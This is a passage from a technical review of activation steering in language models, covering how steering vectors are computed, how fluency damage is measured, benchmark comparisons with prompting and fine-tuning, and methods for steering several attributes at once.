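# Limits of activation steering: several concepts at once, long generations and unnatural activations

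## How activation steering works and how its damage is measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. In the most common version, the experimenter picks a concept such as anger, refusal or weddings, finds a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and adds that list to the activations partway through the computation. This tends to shift the output towards the concept, while subtracting the list tends to shift it the other way.

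Activation steering needs no training run. An experimenter can add a vector at any weight, which gives finer control than including or omitting a word in a prompt. Safety researchers use steering to curb unwanted behaviour, and to provoke it when they want to test a model's safety training.

### Inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many early steering experiments, has 48 layers, and each activation contains 1,600 numbers.

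A layer does not replace the activation. It computes an update and adds it, and the running total is called the residual stream. In the notation of Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, each layer makes two such additions to the activation x of a token:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Norm rescales the activation to a standard size before it enters attention or the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

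Because layers only add to the sum they receive, a vector added at layer 13 is still part of the sum when it enters layer 14. Attention also carries the change to later tokens. For each token, it computes a key, which later tokens are matched against, and a value, which holds the content they pick up. The model stores both in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token, so keys and values computed from steered activations remain in use for the rest of the text.

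### Building a steering vector and adding it

Activation steering took shape within a few months of 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a method they called activation addition. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued other prompts. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult and the steered model a declaration of love. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made such interventions part of a broader programme, which looks for directions in the activations that track a concept such as honesty and then uses the same directions to control the model.

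A single pair of prompts makes a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al.) They took multiple-choice questions and wrote each one out twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that displays a behaviour and once by the other letter. The two versions differ in one token, so most of what the question itself contributes cancels in the subtraction. For a dataset D of questions p with answer letters c₊ and c₋, the steering vector is

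v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

where a is the activation at the chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. The result is a difference of means: the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. To steer, the experimenter replaces an activation h by

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α steers away from the behaviour.

As an example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two texts about weddings give the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6), and two texts on other subjects give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The wedding vector v is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), and its length is 5. If a token's activation is h = (10, 0), steering with α = 1 changes it to (13, 4), and steering with α = 2 changes it to (16, 8).

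Experimenters can obtain v in other ways. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) takes the average activation on texts with the wanted property and subtracts the average on a sample of training data, which helps when a concept has no obvious opposite. Zou and colleagues also tried computing a new vector for each input by running that input through the model under two opposed prompts. This steered more strongly than a fixed vector but required extra computation for each answer. Another source is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. These directions are called features, and some match a recognisable topic or trait. An experimenter can use one of those as v without writing contrasting texts.

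Instead of adding a direction, one can remove it. The experimenter computes how far h extends along v and subtracts exactly that part:

h' = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

In the example, h·v is 30 and |v|² is 25, so the formula subtracts 1.2v and leaves (6.4, −4.8), which has no component along v. The size of the change depends on how much of the concept the activation contained, so removal needs no strength setting. It can suppress a concept but not introduce one.

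### Layer, strength and tokens

Adding a steering vector involves choosing a layer, a strength and the tokens to apply it to. Researchers usually choose the layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues did this on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 dialogue model, for seven behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they added the vector from layer 13 at other layers, the effect dropped steeply from about layer 17, possibly because the model had already used the information by then. The best layer varies with the model and the vector. Turner and colleagues found that a wedding vector in GPT-2-XL worked best at layer 6, where more than 90 per cent of the steered completions contained wedding words, against about 2 per cent without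 steering.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across concepts and layers. Vectors for different concepts have different lengths, so Panickssery and colleagues rescaled theirs to a common length before multiplying. Activations also grow in later layers, in GPT-2-XL by about 4.5 per cent per layer through most of the model, or almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41. In the two-number example, α = 1 adds a vector half as long as the activation. At a later layer, where the activation might have length 50, the same α adds a vector only a tenth as long as the activation.

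This ratio matters more than the absolute size because Norm rescales the steered sum to a standard size before attention and the MLP in later layers process it. A larger share for v therefore leaves a smaller share for the original content. With α = 20, the example becomes (70, 80), which points in nearly the same direction as v, and most of what the model had computed about that token is lost. Many experimenters therefore state strength as |αv| / |h|, the length of the addition relative to the length of the activation. A layer sweep at a constant α, such as the one on Llama 2 Chat, compares layers at different relative strengths, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed their choice of layer.

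Papers differ widely in which tokens they steer. Turner and colleagues added their vectors only at the first few positions of the prompt. The mean-centring experiments steered only the final token position. Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the user's prompt, while *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes adding the vector at every position, including the prompt. For a 300-token answer, the same α can therefore be applied a couple of times or several hundred times, so a reported strength means little without the layer and the tokens steered.

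### Measuring the effect and the damage

Every steering experiment needs to measure how strongly the concept appears in the text and how much steering damages the writing. Experimenters commonly use a second language model to judge the concept. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each open-ended answer from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it displayed. They compared a sample of these ratings with their own and found that the two corresponded well. Such a rating, here called a concept score, can still shift with the wording of the judge's instructions, and a judge may have biases that human raters lack. Other experimenters also ask a judge to rate fluency. If the judge is asked only about the concept, text that repeats "wedding" forty times can earn a high score. A single rating for a whole answer also doesn't show where the writing began to fail.

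Multiple-choice questions need no judge, since the experimenter can count the answers that match the behaviour. This count can mislead when the model has stopped answering the question. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) used two checks against this in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. When searching for usable settings, they discarded any at which more than 5 per cent of the outputs were not valid answers, or at which one answer made up more than 95 per cent of the valid ones. The second check is necessary because the matching answers were split evenly between the two options, so a broken model that always picks "A" scores 0.5, the same as a working model with no leaning either way.

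Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token on the basis of those before it. A perplexity of 9 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among nine equally likely tokens. Turner and colleagues used a GPT-3 model to compute it for film reviews that they had steered from positive to negative. With the model OPT, the share of continuations that came out negative rose from 17.5 to 43.2 per cent, and perplexity rose from 8.95 to 24.2. So the steering worked, and the text became markedly less natural.

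However, a model stuck in a loop can get an excellent perplexity score, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Sampling settings can also affect how fluent a steered model appears. Turner and colleagues generated text with a frequency penalty, which makes tokens less likely the more often they have already appeared, and sampled only from the most probable tokens at each step. The penalty suppresses loops that steering might otherwise have caused. The figures they took from other papers came from text generated without either restriction, so some of their method's apparent advantage in fluency may be due to sampling.

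Perplexity can also measure how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote. On this test, the wedding vector improved GPT-2-XL's predictions for sentences about weddings and left its predictions for other sentences about as good as before. Van der Weij and colleagues ran a similar test, counting how often the steered model's most probable token was the correct next one over 500,000 tokens of ordinary text and code. Both tests show whether steering has disturbed general prediction, but they can't detect errors that accumulate when the model continues from its own output.

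Repetition counts catch some damage that perplexity misses. One such count is the share of four-word sequences in an output that appeared earlier in it. It detects loops reliably but misses grammatical nonsense, and it can make a legitimate list or piece of code look worse than it is.

Researchers usually cite benchmark accuracy as evidence that a steered model has kept its abilities. Panickssery and colleagues drew 570 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and cut each down to two options. Llama 2 13B Chat gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they counted as no significant effect. That understates the drop to 0.57, which occurred when they subtracted the hallucination vector. Guessing yields 0.5 on such questions, so the drop removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance. The format is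 also easy, since the model has to produce only one letter. Turner and colleagues found almost no change on nearly 30,000 factual completions when they steered with the wedding vector, but they did not test reasoning.

### Where steering becomes difficult

Most of these early results come from steering one concept at a time, at moderate strength, in answers of a few sentences at most. Steering several concepts at once is harder. Van der Weij and colleagues expected that merging two vectors into one would weaken both. They also expected problems with adding the vectors separately at neighbouring layers, because the vector at layer 11 would be added to activations that the vector at layer 10 had already changed.

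Long outputs are another difficulty, because steering that is harmless over one sentence may do harm when repeated at every token for several pages. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that intervening at every token limits how strong the steering can be before the text deteriorates.

Each layer is trained on the activations that the model produces when it reads and writes text. These activations probably occupy only a thin, curved region of the available space, called the activation manifold. Adding a large enough αv moves h out of that region, and the later layers were not trained to process the result.

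## The trade-off between concept strength and fluency

Steering reduces fluency somewhat even with a single concept in a short answer. Whether this loss is large depends on how well the alternatives work. An experimenter who wants weddings in an answer can ask for them in the prompt, or fine-tune the model by continuing its training on texts about weddings. In two large comparisons, both alternatives added a concept with less damage than most steering methods did.

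### How AxBench rates an answer

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on two of Google's models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Both are instruction-tuned, meaning that they were trained to follow users' requests after first learning to continue text. The benchmark tests steering at two layers of each model, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts come from machine-written labels of sparse autoencoder features, so many are odd things to want in an answer, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". Each concept has 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

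To test a method, they had the model answer ten everyday instructions per concept, in at most 128 tokens. The instructions were unrelated to the concept. They didn't penalize repeated words, reasoning that ordinary users don't apply such a penalty.

GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2: for how well it included the concept (C), how closely it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). When rating fluency, the judge saw only the answer. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three:

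score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is zero if any rating is zero. Suppose an answer about natural selection is full of wedding imagery and still explains natural selection, so that C and I are both 2. With perfect fluency the score is 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2. If the sentences are awkward and F drops to 1, the score is 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If the text is unreadable, the score is 0, although an ordinary average would still give it 1.33. A method can't make up for gibberish by putting more of the concept into it.

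Wu and colleagues show several answers to a real question about natural selection, with "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" as the target concept. The prompted model compared nature to a master artist and was rated C = 1, I = 2 and F = 2, for an overall score of 1.5. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature produced a fluent answer that described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees, rated 1, 1 and 2 for a score of 1.2. Steering with a trained vector produced a string of small words and punctuation, rated 1, 0 and 0 for a score of 0.

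The judge is about as reliable as one more human rater, but human raters agree only moderately with each other. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the rating scheme, reports that five people each scored 30 steered answers for AxBench. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people. Averaging over thousands of answers per method removes most of the random disagreement, but it would not remove a bias shared by all the judge's ratings. Some later studies, such as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), have put the same three questions directly to human raters.

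### Scores by method

The table gives the mean combined score, out of 2 and rounded to two decimals, for nine of the twelve methods.

| Method | Mean | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
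| ReFT-r1 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For the prompting row, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, learns one direction by training it both to detect the concept and to make the model write the example texts. A linear probe is a classifier that separates texts with the concept from texts without it, and its direction serves as the steering vector.

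Difference of means, the standard method, scored about a quarter as high as prompting. The gap was wider in the larger model because prompting improved with size while difference of means hardly changed. All the scores were low, partly because the task is awkward. Even a skilled writer would struggle to fit C++ syntax into an answer about holiday plans.

Where steering ranks depends on whether LoReFT counts as steering. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, although it leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a change to the activations at four layers. Yang and colleagues class it as steering, which would make the second-best method in the table a steering method. The weak results would then come mainly from vectors that an experimenter calculates or learns with little compute and adds at one layer.

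A direction can also be excellent for detecting a concept but poor for producing it. Wu and colleagues measured detection as the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Difference of means scored 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940, the two best results, yet the probe was nearly useless for steering. Tuning may partly explain this, because the researchers chose the training settings of the probe, ReFT-r1 and the supervised steering vector by how well they detected concepts, but those of the fine-tuning methods by how well they steered. Tuning doesn't explain the low steering score of difference of means, which has no such settings.

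The sparse autoencoder features were also handicapped by wrong labels, since steering with a mislabelled feature will fail to produce the concept on the label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features by matching them to the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With the new labels, steering came close to the LoRA result on AxBench but stayed behind prompting. They also kept only features that passed a test predicting how well they would steer, whereas AxBench did not filter its concepts this way. Better labels therefore explain some of the improvement, and selection probably explains some too.

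### What happens as the strength rises

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, from 0.2 to 5 times the concept's largest activation in reference texts. Every increase lowered the instruction rating for every method. The concept rating rose more or less steadily with strength in the later layers, but in the earlier layers it rose and then fell.

Past some strength, steering harder weakens the concept as well as making the text worse. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered personality traits and found that, with some methods, the trait and the coherence of the text declined together beyond a certain strength, which they call oversteering. A likely reason is that a judge can't find a concept in text that has stopped making sense. There is no trade-off in this range, since reducing the strength improves both the expression of the concept and the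 quality of the text.

Below that point the trade-off is real, and the combined score tends to favour moderate steering. For example, a concept's ratings (C, I, F) might be (1, 2, 2) at a low strength, (2, 1, 1) at a medium strength and (2, 0, 0) at a high one. The combined scores are then 1.5, 1.2 and 0, so an experimenter who maximises the score will pick the low strength, at which the concept is only partly present.

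Yang and colleagues measured how steep the trade-off is for 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. The figures below come from the 2B model, with 50 concepts and English prompts, and show the change from the unsteered model on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance to the instruction | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
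| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

Difference of means lost 0.83 points of fluency for each point of concept score gained, while prompting lost 0.015. The comparison is somewhat unfair to difference of means because Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 of 26, where that method had also done worse on AxBench than at layer 10.

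A-PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte's method, trains steering vectors at every layer to imitate the effect of a prompt, and it adjusts the strength for each token according to that token's activation. It added more of the concept than prompting did and reduced fluency only slightly, so changing activations doesn't have to ruin the prose. Relevance dropped more than fluency. Some of that drop comes with the task, since sentences about an unrelated concept leave less room to answer the question, but prompting reduced relevance much less.

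By 2026, a steering method could beat prompting on AxBench's score. But when Yang and colleagues also measured eleven kinds of damage, including lost accuracy on knowledge tests, every steering method that produced more of the concept than prompting also did more damage. Prompting still isn't always the better choice, because a prompt has no strength setting. An experimenter who needs more of the concept than the prompt delivers can get it from A-PSR, but with more damage.

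### Choosing the best strength for each concept

A steering method's score depends on how the experimenter chooses the strength. Suppose the concept "weddings" scores 1.2 at a low strength and 0 at a high one, while "anger" scores 0 at the low strength and 1.2 at the high one. The method averages 1.2 if the experimenter picks the best strength for each concept, but only 0.6 if both concepts use the same strength, even though the vectors are identical.

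AxBench uses the generous rule: Wu and colleagues picked the best of the 14 strengths separately for each concept using five of the ten instructions, then reported the score on the other five. Using separate instructions guards against overstating the true score, which the highest of 14 noisy averages will usually do, but steering still benefits from the tuning. Anyone deploying the method would need a judge and a set of trial answers for each new concept, and the chosen strength might not suit other kinds of prompt. Prompting was not tuned this way, since the researchers scored one answer per instruction from a single prompt. It still scored higher, which makes the AxBench result against difference of means stronger than the scores alone suggest.

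Other papers choose the strength differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues used one strength per method for the figures in the table above. They chose it on the evaluation prompts and acknowledge that this is slightly optimistic, though a single number fitted to hundreds of concepts can gain little by chance. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), an interpretability study, tried six strengths and reported the best average. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each feature by cross-validation, repeatedly choosing on one part of the answers and scoring on the rest. They contrast this with AxBench, which they describe as using one strength for all features. Wu and colleagues' own account of AxBench contradicts that description, so the choice of strength is unlikely to explain why the newer scores are higher.

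### Adding a concept, removing one, and instruction-tuned models

AxBench only tests adding a concept, and only on instruction-tuned models. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) varies both the task and the type of model. It tests base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, at 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. It compares prompting and LoRA fine-tuning with three steering methods. The first, contrastive activation addition, is the difference-of-means method that Panickssery and colleagues had used on Llama 2. The second, inference-time intervention, adds a direction taken from a classifier. The third, Linear AcT, rescales and shifts the activations so that their overall distribution matches the one found on texts with the concept.

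To test adding concepts, the researchers chose 60 everyday ones, such as carrot, kidney and golf, with 400 training sentences each. The models responded to 100 generic prompts such as "Tell a story", giving 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens for every combination of model, method and concept. A 32-billion-parameter language model served as judge and rated the texts on AxBench's three questions. In a blind check of about 1,200 texts, the researchers' ratings agreed well with the judge's on the concept (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and fairly well on fluency (0.62). Agreement was weaker on following the instruction (0.46), mostly because the judge accepted answers that merely restated the prompt.

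In the base models, prompting and fine-tuning produced texts that were more relevant to the concept and more fluent than the steered ones. Whenever steering added the concept, fluency and adherence to the prompt dropped considerably, partly because the models began to repeat themselves. Contrastive activation addition had the best balance of the three steering methods. Steering became less effective as Qwen model size increased, while prompting became more effective, much as it had on the two Gemma models.

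Macocco and colleagues tested concept removal by trying to reduce toxic language. They estimated the steering changes from 356 highly toxic texts and 379 harmless ones, fine-tuned on 455 cases in which a toxic prompt had a harmless continuation, and tested every method on prompts written to provoke toxicity. The order reversed, with all three steering methods removing more toxicity than prompting or fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a provocative prompt can counteract the instruction to be polite that precedes it, whereas steering changes the activations whatever the prompt contains. The experiment used only one kind of content and ten fixed prompts, and the researchers accept that more elaborate prompts might do better. Their fluency ratings come from the experiments on adding concepts, so they don't show how removal affects fluency.

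Steering barely added concepts to the output of the instruction-tuned models. Concept ratings were only slightly higher than those of the unsteered models, and most of the texts looked the same as unsteered ones. When asked to imagine a world, a tuned model described one competently but left the concept out. Fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2 because the texts had changed so little. Steering worked better on toxicity, which it reduced at least mildly. These results matter in practice because the chatbots that companies deploy are instruction-tuned.

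Instruction-tuned models can be steered. A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.3 points out of 2 in the smaller of the two Gemma models, both of which are instruction-tuned. Panickssery and colleagues also steered a chat model, adding their vector at a single layer. Macocco and colleagues applied the same kind of vector to the attention outputs of every layer, but they report one result per method rather than a curve over strengths. Their steered text was fluent but contained almost none of the concept, which happens with any method when the strength is too low. The result fits a tuned model that can't be steered at any strength, but it fits equally well one that needs a higher strength than its base version. Only a sweep of strengths on both versions could separate these explanations, and Macocco and colleagues recommend a sweep before choosing a setup.

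### Perplexity as a measure of quality

Many steering papers report perplexity as their only check on fluency. Macocco and colleagues compared average perplexity with average fluency ratings across 48 combinations of model and method. The rank correlation was 0, meaning that the order of the combinations by perplexity was unrelated to their order by fluency.

Examples with the concept "carrot" show that low perplexity does not always mean good writing. A text that repeated "carrots are carrot" six times had a perplexity of 4.29, the lowest and therefore best score of the five examples listed. A sensible sentence about beta-carotene scored 5.15. The question "What is the sound of the carrot?" is well written but scored 50.31, because it is short and puts a word in an unusual place. Perplexity is therefore a poor way to compare writing quality across methods, since steering often produced loops,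 which lower it, and fine-tuning often produced ornate prose, which raises it.

The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, did better. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The carrot loop contains 3 different words among 18, a ratio of 0.17, while the question contains 6 among 7, a ratio of 0.86. Across the 48 combinations, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with rated fluency. It works because these texts failed mainly through repetition. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage from better steering methods. It also falls as a text gets longer and common words recur, so it isn't suitable for comparing texts of very different lengths.

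The zero correlation comes from pooling methods that fail in opposite ways, so perplexity might still track damage within one method as steering strength rises. But a low perplexity alone is not evidence that steered text reads well, and fluency claims that rest only on perplexity deserve little weight.

### Whether prompting is the right comparison

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. They accept that the comparison matters for most practical uses, but argue that steering is also useful as an experiment on the model's internals. If a researcher believes that a feature represents baseball, and amplifying it makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence for the belief. Prompting the model to write about baseball provides no evidence about the feature.

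The objection is right about that use. A researcher who wants to know what a direction does should compare it with other directions, such as the control Yang and colleagues used, which was computed after shuffling the labels on the training texts. The AxBench results even support the case for such experiments. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly, but steering with its direction barely produced them, so detection alone would have been misleading about what the direction does in the model.

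The objection doesn't apply to methods proposed for controlling a chatbot, because the user cares about the text, and a prompt is an easier and usually better way to add a concept. Fluency still matters in research on a model's internals. When strong steering produces broken text with a few baseball words in it, the experiment may be showing how the feature acts in a model that no longer processes activations in its usual way. The evidence is stronger when the concept appears at a steering strength that keeps the text fluent.

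## Steering several attributes at once

A company that deploys a chatbot may want its answers to be brief, in German and free of flattery. Papers on combined steering call each of these an attribute, a word that covers concepts, personality traits, behaviours and languages. The simplest way to steer k attributes is to compute a steering vector for each and add them all:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

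Each vector may work well alone and still fail in this sum.

### Five behaviours in one model

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues tried to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours at once: agreeableness, wealth seeking, anti-immigration views, political sycophancy and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). They had about 1,000 two-option questions per behaviour and computed each steering vector from 500 of them. One myopia question was a choice between an 8 per cent chance of winning $100 today and a 12 per cent chance of winning $200 in a month. The score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour, so each test depended on a single answer token. When they steered one behaviour at a time, they could both raise and lower every score except the one for sycophancy.

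They then merged the five vectors into one and applied it at layer 15. They tested eight versions, summing or averaging the vectors, weighting them equally or by the strengths that had worked best individually, and adding or subtracting the result. Only myopia moved substantially in the intended direction, and not reliably. Subtracting the weighted sum should have reduced myopia but raised it above its unsteered level. Anti-immigration answers generally moved in the wrong direction, becoming rarer when the merged vector was added and more common when it was subtracted. No version had much effect on wealth seeking. With some versions, the model gave the same answer to nearly every question.

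Adding the vectors separately worked better than merging them. Van der Weij and colleagues added myopia at layer 11, wealth seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and anti-immigration at 15, and varied one shared strength from −2 to 2. Myopia and wealth seeking moved about as far as they had when steered individually. Anti-immigration responded only at small strengths, where agreeableness moved the wrong way. At strengths of 1 and −1, the model's accuracy in predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points. Interaction between neighbouring layers did less harm than merging, though they had expected it to be a problem.

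The comparison was uneven, however, because the experiment tested 81 strengths for separate steering but only a few fixed ones for the merged vectors. Some weights were also lopsided. For subtraction at layer 15, sycophancy had a weight of 5 and anti-immigration 0.5, so the sycophancy vector may have dominated the sum even though it had almost no effect on sycophancy itself. The experiment is good evidence that the easiest ways of merging vectors fail, but it doesn't establish that steering five behaviours at one layer is impossible.

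### The arithmetic of adding vectors

The length of a sum of vectors and the overlap between its parts can both cause trouble. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Take five orthogonal steering vectors of length 1, each of which works best alone at strength 8. If an experimenter adds all five at that strength, the activation moves by 8 along each one, as intended. But the total change has length

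√(5 × 8²) = √320 ≈ 17.9

If five steering vectors that don't overlap, each of length 8 and effective on its own, are added to an activation of length 40, the total change is 0.45 times the activation's length. One vector alone gives 0.2, and the text may break down somewhere in between. Averaging the five avoids this, but it moves the activation only 8/5 = 1.6 along each vector, a fifth of the strength that worked. Keeping the total length at 8 gives each vector 8/√5 ≈ 3.6. So if the text breaks down beyond a certain total change, even vectors with no overlap can't all have their full effect.

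Overlap makes the strengths themselves wrong. When an experimenter adds two vectors of length 1 at strength 8, the activation moves along the first by 8 + 8c, where c is their cosine. With c = 0.3, the vectors reinforce each other and the movement is 10.4, more than the strength that worked best. With c = −0.3, they partly cancel and it is 5.6. The same cancellation occurs when the experimenter adds one vector and subtracts another with a cosine of 0.3. For any number of vectors of length 1, the movement along vector i is

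αᵢ + Σ αⱼcᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other vectors j. Five vectors at strength 8 whose cosines are all 0.3 give 8 + 4 × 2.4 = 17.6 along each, more than double the intended amount.

Using separate layers doesn't avoid either problem entirely. The residual stream keeps what each layer adds to it, so by layer 15 it contained the sum of all five vectors that van der Weij and colleagues had added. But layers 12 to 14 had to process only some of them, and each layer could act on the earlier vectors before the next one was added.

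### Steering only the tokens that need it

An experimenter can also reduce the number of vectors that meet at any one token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, do this with a method called MAT-Steer. It gives each attribute t a steering vector θₜ and a gate Gₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's activation a:

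Gₜ(a) = σ(wₜ·a + bₜ)

a' = a + Σ Gₜ(a)θₜ

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and MAT-Steer learns wₜ, bₜ and θₜ during training. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly shut at "the". After adding the vectors, MAT-Steer rescales the activation to its original length, so extra vectors can change its direction but not its length.

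Training uses examples of good and bad answers for each attribute and minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- the difference between the steered activations of bad answers and the activations of good answers, compared as whole distributions rather than only by their averages;
- the squared gate values on good answers, which need no correction;
- the gate values on bad answers, so that only the most relevant vectors act on each token;
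- the squared cosines between the steering vectors.

The last term is the orthogonality penalty. A pair with cosine 0.3 adds 0.09 to it each time the pair is counted, and the formula counts each pair twice. Because this is a penalty, not a strict rule, two related attributes can keep some overlap if that improves the rest of the total.

Nguyen and colleagues first steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness and away from toxicity and bias at the same time. On a separate multiple-choice test for each attribute, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9 to 61.9 per cent for truthfulness, from 48.1 to 57.6 for toxicity and from 51.8 to 60.3 for bias. LITO, the best rival steering method overall, reached 58.6, 54.1 and 58.1. They then combined five attributes of written answers: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4o rated each attribute, and MAT-Steer had a higher average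 rating than LITO on 55.8 per cent of the answers.

An average score can hide a failure, because large gains on four attributes can outweigh a loss on the fifth. *ORBIT* (2026) introduces a steering method that rotates activations and needs no training. To avoid this problem with averages, it uses a score that is positive only if every attribute improves. It also reports the fraction of attributes that improved and the smallest improvement. MAT-Steer's win rates don't include a check that every attribute improved.

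MAT-Steer's gates selected which tokens to steer. On 100 toxic texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates 0.14, and MAT-Steer intervened on 3.9 tokens per text. On 100 neutral texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08, and MAT-Steer intervened on 0.6 tokens per text.

Selecting tokens also seems to have mattered more than separating the vectors. The full method reached 61.94 per cent accuracy on truthfulness. Accuracy fell to 59.69 per cent without the orthogonality penalty and to 57.37 per cent without the penalty on correcting good answers. Nguyen and colleagues reported this comparison only for truthfulness. Orthogonality is meant to stop one attribute from harming another, so the scores for toxicity and bias would have been more informative.

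### Computing the direction from a classifier

In MAT-Steer's three-attribute test, no single answer had to display several attributes at once. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Beyond Linear Steering* and offer two sets of questions that avoid it, both created with GPT-4o-mini. A model can answer ToneBank's questions in any of six conversational tones and DebateMix's in any of ten debating styles. The researchers steered towards one, two or three of these tones or styles at a time.

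Their method, K-Steering, has no fixed steering vectors. The experimenter collects activations from answers in each tone and trains a small neural network to recognise the tone from an activation. This classifier gives an activation a score for each tone. While the language model writes, K-Steering computes

L = −(average score of the wanted tones) + (average score of the unwanted tones)

and then changes the activation to

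a' = a − α∇L

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so a step in the opposite direction raises the wanted scores and lowers the unwanted ones. The experimenter can take several steps, computing a new gradient for each.

The classifier's hidden layers make the gradient depend on the activation, so a combination of tones can have its own direction that changes from one text to another. If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same at every activation, and K-Steering would amount to adding an average of fixed vectors.

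Oozeer and colleagues compared K-Steering with averaged difference-of-means vectors in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each combination, they looked for the highest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text coherent. A separate classifier on the last layer's activations estimated the probability of the wanted attributes, and they measured success as the rise in that probability. The rise was larger with K-Steering in 14 of 15 comparisons. The table averages the ToneBank results over the three models.

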